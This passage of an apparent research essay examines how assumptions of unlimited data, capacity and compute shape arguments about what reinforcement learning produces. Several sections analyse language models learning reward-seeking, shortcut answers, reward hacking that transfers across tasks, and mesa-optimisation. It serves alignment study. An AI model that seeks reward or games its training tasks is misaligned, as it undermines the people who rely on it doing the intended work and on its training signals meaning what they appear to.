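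More all-A questions would not have helped, because always choosing A earns the same reward on them as solving them. Mishra and colleagues instead gave the models 200 more updates on shuffled mathematics questions, which included cases where the two strategies earn different rewards. Some models recovered almost completely on the mathematics questions, and others did not. On a small set of general-knowledge questions, which the new data did not cover, two of the three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still chose A about 84% of the time.

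Training for honesty involves a similar ambiguity. If an evaluator judges every training answer correctly, an honest model and a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict will get the same scores. They will differ only on questions where the evaluator would be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may produce the model that predicts the verdict even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training.

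### "Perfect training and infinite data"

One could avoid these problems by defining "infinite data" to include every situation the system will ever meet. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, takes a similar approach in *clarifying inner alignment terminology*. He calls an objective "outer aligned" if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" have aims that would not lead to harmful actions if pursued without mistakes. He meant the definition to separate faults in the objective from faults in generalisation. An objective that rewards making paperclips is not outer aligned, because unlimited data would only make the model better at making paperclips.

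A commenter asked which distribution the infinite data came from. Hubinger added a footnote that defines the limit as optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters. For reinforcement learning, he defines it as the optimal policy in the decision process the agent actually experiences.

Another commenter objected that memorising the answers would meet this condition, and suggested covering every data point that the model *could* encounter. Hubinger replied that this was harder to define and stronger than he needed, because he wanted only the best answer to every input the model is actually given, including after deployment. A sharper version of the objection followed, which was that if memorising always counts as optimal, and a model that memorises is never trying to do what people want, then no objective can be outer aligned.

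This argument is strong if alignment is about motivation, but much weaker if it is about behaviour. A table with the best answer to every input that a system will ever receive makes no mistakes by the standard of the objective. Any harm it does therefore comes from a flaw in the objective, which is what Hubinger wanted the definition to identify.

In a related discussion, a critic pointed out that even if the definition includes data from deployment, it doesn't specify how much. A defender of the definition replied that perfect loss in supervised learning requires a correct answer on every data point, however rare. The critic responded that with infinite data, identical medical scans would turn up for patients with and without cancer. No model could then be right every time, and the best prediction would depend on how often each case occurred.

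As an invented example, suppose 60% of patients with a certain scan have cancer in the training data, but only 30% do in deployment. If 98% of the infinite data comes from training, 59% of the patients with that scan have cancer and the best single answer is "cancer". If only 25% comes from training, 37.5% have cancer and the best answer is "no cancer". Both datasets are infinite and cover the same scans. The critic concluded that the definition would classify a failure to generalise as a fault in the objective.

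Hubinger's definition may still be useful for classifying failures. But it can't support a prediction about a system trained on a particular distribution, because it assumes coverage that the system may lack.

### Does variety favour reward-seeking?

Variety can mean more kinds of task as well as more situations within one task. Many habits work in only a few kinds of task, but working out what will be rewarded and then doing it might work in nearly all of them. This suggests that training on enough different tasks would produce a reward-seeker.

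On a single task, reinforcement learning may amplify whichever successful motivation was more common at the start. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, a model has three patterns of thought. One usually fails the task. The other two, one aligned and one misaligned, succeed equally often in training, but the misaligned one leads to bad behavior elsewhere. Under exact policy gradients, the more common of the two successful patterns gets larger updates, so its lead grows.

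For example, if training starts with 6% aligned, 4% misaligned and 90% ineffective thinking, the same equations give about 91% aligned and 8% misaligned thinking by the time ineffective thinking has fallen to 1%. Swapping the aligned and misaligned starting shares swaps their final shares but leaves the reward curve unchanged. Geodesic leaves the number and variety of tasks for later work.

A March 2026 post, *Physics of RL*, takes up that question with another toy model. It defines a reward-seeker loosely, as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward in many environments and acts on that reasoning. In each environment the model has three variables:

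- p, the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking reasoning
- r, the expected reward when it does (the "reward-seeking skill")
- l, the expected reward when it does not (the "local skill")

The expected reward in that environment is p × r + (1 − p) × l. Each variable is a sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, of an underlying number that training adjusts. If z is the number behind p, gradient ascent on the expected reward raises z at a rate proportional to

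p(1 − p)(r − l)

Reward-seeking therefore spreads while it earns more reward than the local habits, but it spreads slowly while it is rare. This resembles replicator dynamics, the equations biologists use for types that compete within a population, but here r and l also change. Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it. The two skills can also improve at different speeds, which the post calls their "learnabilities".

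In a single environment, the result depends on whether reward-seeking becomes dominant before the local habits learn to earn as much reward. Suppose reward-seeking starts at p = 1% and always earns 1, while the local habits start by earning 0.5 and the gap shrinks as e^(−t). With all rates set to 1, p rises only from 1% to about 1.005% as the gap closes. Both approaches then earn full reward, so further training favours neither. Even an endless run could leave a model that has in effect memorised a lookup table of good actions for every training environment, as the post points out. Reward-seeking can still become dominant in one environment if the local habits improve slowly, or if reward-seeking starts no better but improves much faster.

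Suppose the model trains on N such environments at once. Suppose also that reward-seeking transfers perfectly, so an update in one environment raises p in all of them, while local habits don't transfer at all. Reward-seeking then spreads N times as fast, but local habits catch up at the same speed as before. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, p ends at about 2% with 100 environments and about 97% with 300. The critical number, at which p reaches one half, is about 220. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the critical number is about 2,000.

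*Physics of RL* finds the same kind of threshold with its fuller equations. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to win, and the relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The result also held in simulations where the environments differed and where similar environments shared more of what the model learned.

The result depends on which skills transfer. In the example, if local habits transferred as well as reward-seeking did, both would develop N times as fast, p would end at 1.005% for every N, and there would be no critical number. A reply to the post observes that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably generalises well too. Training on varied tasks might therefore strengthen such general skills and leave reward-seeking rare.

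The post describes several of its other assumptions as unrealistic. It classifies every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, adds transfers between environments linearly, and assumes that improving a local skill never helps the reward-seeking one. Dropping this last assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to win, because a reward-seeker could also use the local skills. Another reply argues that the model needs a penalty for maintaining skills. One general skill might then replace many local ones because it incurs a smaller penalty, or reward-seeking might disappear because it adds nothing to the local skills it relies on.

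Nobody has measured a critical number in a real language model. The post proposes fine-tuning a model until it sometimes reasons about reward, then training it on single environments to measure the skill gaps and transfers. The last step is to check whether, with more environments, reward-seeking takes over even when it starts out rarer. Existing evidence on transfer is mixed. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models trained on coding tasks chosen to be exploitable in many different ways also cheated at other tasks, but sometimes didn't take obvious shortcuts.

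## Unlimited model capacity

A larger network can represent more functions, and a large enough one can always represent a good policy. Universal approximation theorems make this precise. In the best-known version, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, keeping the error within any chosen margin above zero everywhere in the region. The layer must be wide enough, and its neurons must apply a suitable non-polynomial function.

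With one input, the network is easy to construct. A common type of neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is its input. Three of these make a tent:

max(0, x − a) − 2 max(0, x − a − w) + max(0, x − a − 2w)

This tent-shaped function is zero up to a, rises to a height of w at a + w, and is zero again from a + 2w onwards. A curve can be approximated by adding overlapping tents, each scaled so that its peak lies on the curve. If the curve's slope never exceeds 1, placing the peaks 0.02 apart keeps the error within 0.01. An interval of length 1 then needs about 50 tents. With ten inputs, a grid with the same spacing has about 10¹⁷ points.

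This network is in effect a lookup table with the gaps filled in. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them, and it doesn't cover inputs outside the region.

### A maze with 40 cells

Suppose a maze has a fixed exit and 40 cells, each open or walled. There are 2⁴⁰ layouts, or about 1.1 trillion. A lookup-table policy for all of them needs an entry for every open cell in every layout, because the agent could be standing in any of those cells. That makes about 22 trillion entries. Choosing among four moves takes two bits, so the table holds about 44 trillion bits.

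*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models retained after training on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing the maze table would take about 12 trillion parameters.

A general rule is much shorter. It labels the exit 0, the open cells next to it 1, their unlabelled open neighbours 2, and so on. It then always steps to a cell with a lower number. This takes a few lines of code and works in every layout. With 50 cells, the rule would stay the same, while the table would need 1,280 times as many entries.

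So a small network needs something like the rule to do well in nearly all layouts, but an unlimited network doesn't. The table and the rule earn the same return in every maze, so if one is optimal, both are. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model which learns the correct output for each input separately will never be a "mesa-optimizer", the paper's term for a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on some objective. A policy can therefore earn the highest possible reward without having any internal goal.

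This doesn't require unlimited capacity, because a network only has to store the mazes it trains on. For a million layouts, the table has about 20 million entries and fits in about 11 million parameters.

### Whether training finds the table

A network large enough to memorise a table of answers may still learn the rule that produces them. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on half of the table for division modulo a prime number. For each network size, they compared the time taken to generalise with the time taken to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information. Some networks with more than enough capacity to memorise the table generalised faster than they memorised, and did so with no delay. Larger networks often memorised the training entries first and generalised later.

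Extra capacity made memorising much faster. If f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill, the number of passes over the data needed to memorise it was roughly

12 × e^(11.1 f)

Data that fills half the capacity takes about 3,100 passes, data that fills a tenth takes about 37, and extrapolating to unlimited capacity gives 12. Unlimited capacity may therefore make a table quick to learn, and not just possible to represent. But the result depends on the task. Song and Ye's fitted formulas predicted that for primes above about 168, no network of any size would reliably memorise before it generalised. They tested this at 197 and 199, and at both primes every network size had at least one run in ten with no delay between memorising and generalising.

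When a network has limited capacity, training it on more data can lead it to learn general patterns. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, they memorised less and generalised more.

### Two kinds of infinitely wide network

An infinitely wide network can be lazy or can learn features, depending on how its starting weights and learning rate scale with its width. Consider one hidden layer of n neurons. The output is the sum of the neurons' activities, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. A gradient step changes a neuron's activity in proportion to its outgoing weight and the learning rate. Two ways of scaling these quantities compare as follows:

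| | Kernel scaling | Feature-learning scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Size of outgoing weights at the start | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Learning rate for the hidden layer | constant | proportional to n |
| Change in each neuron's activity per step | about 1/√n | about 1 |
| Change in the output per step | about 1 | about 1 |

Under kernel scaling, which makes the network lazy, training changes the activity of each of the n neurons by about 1/√n. That change is scaled by another 1/√n on its way to the output, so each neuron changes the output by about 1/n. These n contributions push in the same direction, so together they change the output by about 1. With a million neurons, each activity changes by only about a thousandth.

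Because the parameters move so little, a linear approximation around their starting values θ₀ describes the network throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

A step on a training input x′ then changes the output for another input x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are to the network. Jacot and colleagues introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that under this scaling, as the width grows, K converges to a fixed function that stays the same over any bounded training time. The trained network's output for a new maze is its starting output plus a weighted sum of K's values between that maze and each training maze. Training sets the weights in this sum, but K is fixed before training begins.

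Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified a broad family of scalings. The network's internal values grow without bound if the learning rate is too high for the width, and its output never changes if the rate is too low. Yang and Hu proved that every scaling between these extremes gives either a kernel limit or a feature-learning limit, but not both.

Yang and Hu also calculated both limits for a system that learns to represent words as lists of numbers. The representations of American cities and states formed separate groups in the feature-learning limit but stayed essentially random in the kernel limit. Yang and Hu proved that pretraining in the kernel limit gives no advantage over random starting weights when engineers replace the output layer and train the network on a new task. Since modern language models depend on pretraining, this is strong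 evidence that the kernel limit does not describe how they acquire their abilities.

### New goals from fixed features

If a network starts with random weights and trains in the kernel limit, training can't build a new goal inside it, such as a representation of reward that guides its choices, because its neurons' responses to each input never change. The network could still earn full reward in every training maze. The feature-learning limit allows new representations, but Yang and Hu's theorem shows only that the neurons' responses change, not that they come to represent a goal.

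Some researchers think fixed features matter less than this suggests. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that an infinitely wide network already has so many features that training can pick out useful ones without changing any. In his experiments, kernel models did worse than finite networks even when he prevented the finite networks from learning features. He attributes the gap to the optimiser, and it disappeared when he built a kernel model that trains more like Adam. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) defines features by combining very small changes across many neurons, and shows that these features do evolve in the kernel limit. So inferring "no new goal" from "each neuron's response stays fixed" also assumes that a new goal would have to appear in individual neurons' responses, which nobody has established.

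The starting weights matter too. If training starts from a pretrained language model, its features may already represent rewards, graders and human approval. Linear training could then make these features much more influential without creating any new ones.

### Which limit describes large models

Engineers usually give the output weights a starting size of about 1/√n and use one learning rate for the whole network. Yang and Hu showed that the learning rate must then shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep training stable, and that this leads to the kernel limit. Yet real networks with this set-up learn features. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that they do so because they have finite width and are trained with larger steps than the theory allows.

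Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that finite width doesn't fully explain why such large steps are stable, because the loss function also matters. With squared error, the gradient grows with the logits, so if the logits blow up, the next update does too. With cross-entropy, the gradient depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1, so the learning rate can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. At that rate the logits still grow without bound, but every hidden layer after the first keeps learning features, even at infinite width.

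In experiments with language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the best learning rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the model's width, when the models included the usual trainable normalisation layers. A model 16 times wider therefore needed a learning rate about 4 times lower, rather than 16 times lower. The theory also predicts that very wide networks memorise each training example after a single update. A network in this limit can do so while also learning features.

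It is less clear how well feature-learning theory describes long training runs. The theory assumes that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs to the same degree at every width. Haas and colleagues found that this was roughly true even after about 2,000 batches, but *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that it holds only briefly at the start of training. Kernel theory is further from practical models. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) proves results for transformers in a nearly kernel-like regime, but the proof requires a width that grows exponentially with the dimension of the model's representations, which is far beyond any practical size for typical language models.

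Fine-tuning can look much more linear. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared publicly released language models with linear approximations around the models they were fine-tuned from. The KL divergence between each model's predictions and its approximation's, which is zero when they are identical, was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained on worked answers. The internal features also changed much less in the models trained with reinforcement learning.

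These models differed in training data as well as training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Training on example answers can also stay close to linear. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), the kernel kept almost the same direction throughout fine-tuning, which suggests the model mostly amplified features it already had.

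The linear approximation can fail if training continues. It began to break down when Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps. The model solved more of the problems that the original model had never solved, but forgot how to solve some easier ones. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking by a similar change, in which a network first fits the training data with its initial features and later learns new ones that generalise. If reinforcement learning on language models follows this pattern, short runs would mainly strengthen motivations that the pretrained model can already represent, and longer runs would have more scope to build new ones.

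### Large capacity or scarce capacity

Some arguments about model size need capacity to be large, while others need it to be scarce. The argument that a big enough network could contain a planner needs large capacity, and shows only that a planner is possible. The argument that a network must learn a general rule because it can't store every answer needs scarce capacity, so it loses its main premise when capacity is unlimited. Hubinger and colleagues use both kinds of argument. They expect limited size to favour compact policies such as optimisers, but they also expect training to reach optimisers more easily in larger models. Both arguments can hold at once only at intermediate sizes, where the network has room for a planner but can't store every answer.

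Whether a model's capacity is scarce depends on the data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 3.6 gigabytes, so it can't hold most of that text word for word. Suppose developers then fine-tune the same model on 10,000 tasks, each with an answer 1,000 bits long. Storing all the answers would take about 3 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the model. Lack of space might explain why the model learned general patterns from the text, but it wouldn't explain why fine-tuning would produce a general goal. That would need another explanation, such as a general goal being faster to learn or transferring better between tasks.

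## The order in which the limits are taken

Whether a model's capacity is scarce depends on how much data it trains on. Anyone who assumes that capacity and data are both unlimited therefore has to specify which one grows first, or how fast each grows.

Suppose f(k, n) is some result of training that depends on two quantities, k and n. To take the double limit with k first, we hold n fixed and find the value f approaches as k grows without bound, then find what those values approach as n grows. The limits commute if taking n first gives the same answer. A stricter definition also requires the same answer when k and n grow together, at any relative rates.

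### Stored answers

Suppose a model can store k answers and trains on n distinct situations, each with its own correct answer. If it relies only on stored answers, it can handle a fraction min(1, k/n) of the situations.

| How the quantities grow | Share that storage can handle in the limit |
|---|---|
| Capacity first, then data | 1 |
| Data first, then capacity | 0 |
| Together, with k = cn | min(1, c) |

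If capacity grows first, a lookup table can handle every training situation, so perfect performance doesn't require a general rule. If data grows first, the model can store answers for almost none of the situations, so if it does well in most of them, it must be using rules that each cover many situations. If the number of answers the model can store, k, is always 0.3 times the number of situations, n, it can store 30% of the answers and needs rules for the other 70%.

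Even when the data limit is taken first, it shows only that a model needs a rule to succeed, and the model might still fail. When the capacity limit is taken first, the model doesn't need a rule but may still learn one, as the small transformers did when they generalised despite having room to memorise. The value of k also depends on more than the number of parameters. Song and Ye measured a capacity of about 0.8 bits per parameter in those transformers, compared with the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues found in theirs.

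Morris and colleagues also tested how well an outsider could tell from a model's loss whether a given passage had been in its training data. Their formula for the test's success depends only on the ratio of capacity to data. They checked it on two models, one with 12.6 times as many parameters as the other, scaled the data by the same factor, and got nearly the same results for both. With about 12 passages per thousand parameters (1.5 million passages for the smaller model and 19 million for the larger), the test scored 0.98 on the smaller model and 0.96 on the larger. With about 110 per thousand, it scored 0.53 and 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5.

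### Width and depth

"An infinitely large network" involves two limits, because a network can grow in width (neurons per layer) or depth (number of layers). *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, 2023) calls these limits commutative for a given quantity if that quantity approaches the same value however fast width n and depth L each go to infinity. A weaker definition requires only that the value be the same whether width or depth goes to infinity first, so it doesn't cover networks whose width and depth are similar.

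Hayou studies the correlation between a network's internal representations of two inputs, before any training. If the correlation is 1, the network has lost the difference between their directions. As a rough picture of a plain network, each layer adds a random error with a variance of about 1/n, so L layers add about L/n. If width grows first, the error vanishes and the correlation has a definite value. If width and depth grow in a fixed ratio, the error remains, and the correlation stays random however large the network gets. (This contrast requires a modified type of neuron. With ordinary ones, the correlation goes to 1 in both cases.)

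Many modern networks have skip connections, which add each layer's output to its input. Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, proved that the limits commute at the start of training if each layer's contribution is multiplied by 1/√L. In the rough picture, this factor cuts the error variance to about 1/(nL) per layer, or 1/n in total, at any depth. It also limits the total growth of the average squared signal to (1 + 1/(2L))^L, which never exceeds 1.65. Without the factor, each layer would multiply the average squared signal by 1.5, which comes to 4 × 10¹⁷ after 100 layers.

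Training makes the problem harder, because each gradient step makes every layer's weights depend on the other layers. Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, solved it for networks with skip connections and no nonlinear functions. Their answer depends on what "approaches" means:

- The output converges in probability if the chance of missing the limit by more than any chosen margin goes to zero.
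- It converges in L² if the average squared miss goes to zero, which is a stricter requirement.

Suppose an output misses by L with probability 1/L and is otherwise exactly right. As L grows, the chance of a miss goes to zero, but the average squared miss is L² × 1/L = L, which goes to infinity. Similarly, after one ordinary gradient step in these networks, the width and depth limits commute in probability but not in mean square, because at any fixed width the average squared output goes to infinity as depth grows.

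Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that caps the size of each update, fixes this. With clipping, Zhang and Hayou proved that after any fixed number of steps T, the root-mean-square error is at most

C_T (1/√n + 1/√L)

Making the network four times wider and four times deeper therefore halves the bound. But C_T depends on T, so the theorem doesn't cover a network that trains to convergence before its size goes to infinity. The kernel limit is similarly restricted to bounded training time.

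In their experiments, networks with five different width-to-depth ratios gave different outputs when small but nearly the same output when large. This also held for five kinds of nonlinear network over ten updates. So the order of the limits probably matters little for short training runs with this scaling. The choice of scaling still matters, because Zhang and Hayou note that an earlier proof covers contributions multiplied by 1/L, where the limits also commute but the resulting infinite network trains quite differently.

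### Data and capacity

Linear regression has an exact formula for double descent, in which test error peaks near the size at which a model can just fit its training data. Suppose a model has p parameters and n examples, the labels contain noise of variance σ², and a signal of total strength r² is spread over p independent features. Training picks the minimum-norm solution. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* gives the excess error when p and n go to infinity with a fixed ratio γ = p/n:

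- σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ is below 1
- r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ is above 1

With σ² = 1 and r² = 4, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) implies these values, with and without the best penalty on large weights:

| Parameters per example | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (data first) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
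| 1 | infinite | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited (capacity first) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

When the data limit is taken first, the model learns the signal exactly. When the capacity limit is taken first, it does no better than always predicting zero, because n examples contain almost no information about a signal spread over endlessly many features. If p and n stay equal as they grow, the error without a penalty is higher than in either of those cases. Zhao attributes this peak to sensitivity to noise. The model there has just enough freedom to fit every label, so small errors in the labels can change the solution enormously. The best penalty removes the peak but leaves both ends of the table unchanged.

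More data can therefore raise the error before lowering it. With 100 parameters and no penalty, the formula gives an error of 3 for 50 examples, about 10 for 110 examples and 0.11 for 1,000. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) found a similar effect in a classifier, where at one model size the largest of three training sets gave the highest error.

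In this regression every extra feature dilutes the signal, whereas a larger real network often has more useful features. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, experiments clearly show similar curves in deep networks, but a complete theory is still missing. Morris and colleagues found the peak in language models near the point where the dataset contained as much information as the model could store, which corresponds to k = n in the stored-answers example.

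### Steps and data

In a single pass over endless data, no example repeats, and each gradient step follows the slope of the population loss on average. Endless passes over a finite dataset instead lower the empirical loss, and the model may eventually reproduce the training examples.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when this happens in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if its nearest training photograph was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A network with 4 million parameters produced good new faces after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of photographs. Memorising began only after about 300 steps per photograph, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs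 and about 3 million for 10,000.

Repetition alone doesn't explain the delay. When every step used the whole dataset, each photograph appeared as often in a large dataset as in a small one, but larger datasets still delayed memorising in proportion to their size.

A network of fixed size also never memorises above a certain number of photographs, even with unlimited steps, because it lacks the capacity. It therefore avoids memorising in the end whether steps or data become unlimited first. If capacity becomes unlimited before either of them, unlimited steps lead to memorising unless the number of photographs is exponential in the number of pixels, which no realistic dataset reaches. Growing the data at a fixed number of steps still avoids memorising. The order of steps and data matters here only because capacity became unlimited first.

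*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that, for language models, up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) adds that the gains end at about 40 passes. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that beyond that, the loss on new text can rise again. The formula fitted in the original study of repetition can't show this rise, because it assumes that more passes never hurt. Kim and colleagues note that the study left out most of the runs that overfitted. For endless passes, the formula would therefore predict that the loss levels off, while in real training it gets worse.

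### Fixed data and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues' experiments with 200 million tokens compared several ways of using unlimited compute. They also estimated how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss:

| Recipe | What grows without limit | Estimated best loss | Text the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing, since more passes or parameters eventually hurt | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
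| Regularised | Size of one model | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Joint | Number and size of models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows rely on extrapolation. Among the models Kim and colleagues actually trained, the best single one was worth 2.09 times as much text and a group of five was worth 3.75 times as much. In a separate experiment, they continued training a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. Eight such models, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, together scored 40.6% on average across three tests, while one model trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They put the gain in data efficiency at 17.5 times.

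The joint recipe takes two limits, one in the number of models K and one in the size of each model N. Kim and colleagues let K grow first because it made the training settings easier to tune. They proved that the order doesn't matter if the loss never rises when either quantity grows. To see why, let m be the greatest lower bound on the loss over all finite N and K. For any chosen margin, some pair (N₀, K₀) has a loss within that margin of m, and increasing N or K from there never raises the loss. The loss therefore converges to m whichever limit is taken first, and also when N and K grow without bound together.

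The stored-answers example doesn't meet this condition, since more capacity raises the share that storage can handle and more data lowers it. Language models don't always meet it either. Kim and colleagues had to retune the weight decay and the number of passes at each model size. When they reused the best weight decay for their smallest model, larger models were sometimes worse. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier recipes could make the loss rise with compute. Adjusting the settings with scale and combining several models gave steady improvement on 100 million tokens.

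It also matters whether the settings are tuned before or after taking the limit. When Kim and colleagues retuned the settings for an infinite group of models instead of a single model, the better settings had more passes over the data and less weight decay, so each model overfitted more.

"Unlimited compute" can also mean unlimited processors or unlimited time. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) varied the batch size, which Kim and colleagues had held fixed. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.12 to 2.98. But small batches require many sequential steps, and extra processors can speed these up only so much. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, could take over 20 years to get close to its best loss. Unlimited processors with a one-year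 deadline would therefore produce a different model than unlimited time would.

Letting the data grow afterwards nearly removes the differences between recipes. Kim and colleagues fitted curves for the three recipes, which level off between 1.89 and 1.96 as data becomes unlimited. This gap is small given how noisy they expect the fits to be.

### Growing in a set ratio

Developers with plenty of data usually increase model size and data together, which is called joint scaling. A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Simon and colleagues argue that theories of compute-optimal training probably need limits in which model size and data grow together. If the number of parameters goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed, the model can fit the data perfectly, and the limit no longer describes how loss changes with model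 size.

Growing parameters and data together can give the same limit as growing them one after the other for one quantity, but a different limit for another. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss goes to 1.69 whether parameters grow first, data grows first, or both grow together, because adding parameters or data never raises the loss. The share of the data a model can memorise does depend on the order. If a model stores 3.6 bits per parameter and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, it can store 0.18 bits per token at any size. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to about 2.4 bits per token that even the best model couldn't predict, so the model could memorise about 7% of this unpredictable content. It could memorise all of it if parameters grew first, and almost none if data grew first.

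This calculation assumes that the storage rate Morris and colleagues measured in small models holds at every size. The result also depends on the chosen ratio of tokens to parameters. Kim and colleagues mention that developers who want models that are cheaper to run sometimes use 2,000 tokens per parameter, which would reduce the 7% to 0.07%.

### Arguments that swap the order

Consider this argument:

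1. A large enough network can respond perfectly in every training situation.
2. There are endlessly many situations, so the network can't store an answer for each.
3. A network that responds perfectly must therefore have learned a general rule.

If storage is the reason for the first premise, the premise means that for every dataset there is a network large enough to store it, so capacity grows after the data is fixed. The second premise reverses the order, because it means that for every network there is a dataset too large for it to store. Each premise is true when the limits are taken in its own order, but the argument needs both to be true of the same network and the same data.

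One way to catch the swap is to use actual numbers. If the network has room for a trillion answers and there are a billion situations, the first premise holds and the second fails. If those numbers are reversed, the second holds, but storage capacity no longer justifies the first. One could repair the argument by keeping capacity below the amount of data throughout and showing that a general rule fits in the network and that training finds it.

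It is therefore worth checking what phrases such as "large enough" and "long enough" are relative to, and whether that quantity grows later in the argument. For example, someone might say both that endless training makes a model fit every example exactly and that it keeps bringing new examples. In the face experiments, memorising began at 300 steps per photograph. A run that added photographs fast enough to stay at 100 steps per photograph would never reach that point, even if it continued forever.

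## Bayes-optimal policies

Assuming that a system is Bayes-optimal removes the need to specify which quantity grows first, but it requires a prior, which can determine almost everything the policy does.

Let w(ν) be the prior probability of an environment ν, and V(π, ν) the expected return of a policy π in that environment. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one that maximises

Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over every environment the prior covers. The policy can take account of everything the agent has observed so far, so it can learn as it goes. After each observation, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the environments that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others.

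The optimal policy for the true environment μ, by contrast, maximises V(π, μ) alone, as if the agent knew which environment it was in. In an example from *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Bayes-optimal driver on an unfamiliar track first accelerates and brakes a few times to find out how slippery it is. A driver who already knew how slippery it was would save that time.

Asymptotic optimality is defined for a class of environments and doesn't require a prior. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its expected future return and the best possible future return shrinks to zero over time with probability 1.

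### The arm that the agent never tries

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms in every round, with a discount factor of 0.9. The safe arm pays 0.6 per round. The other arm pays 1 in every round with probability 0.05 and otherwise always pays 0, and a single try reveals which. Staying with the safe arm forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Trying the unknown arm once, then choosing the better arm, is worth

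0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (0 + 0.9 × 6) = 5.63

so the Bayes-optimal agent stays. The safe arm's payments contain no information about the other arm, so the agent faces the same calculation in the next round and makes the same choice, forever. If the unknown arm happens to be a good one, the agent earns 6 where 10 was possible.

| Policy | Return if the unknown arm pays | Return if it doesn't | Average under the prior |
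|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true environment | 10 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Bayes-optimal (never tries) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tries once, then picks the better arm | 10 | 5.4 | 5.63 |

The policy in the last row is asymptotically optimal for these two environments, because after one round it does as well as possible in either. The policy in the first row requires information that the agent doesn't have.

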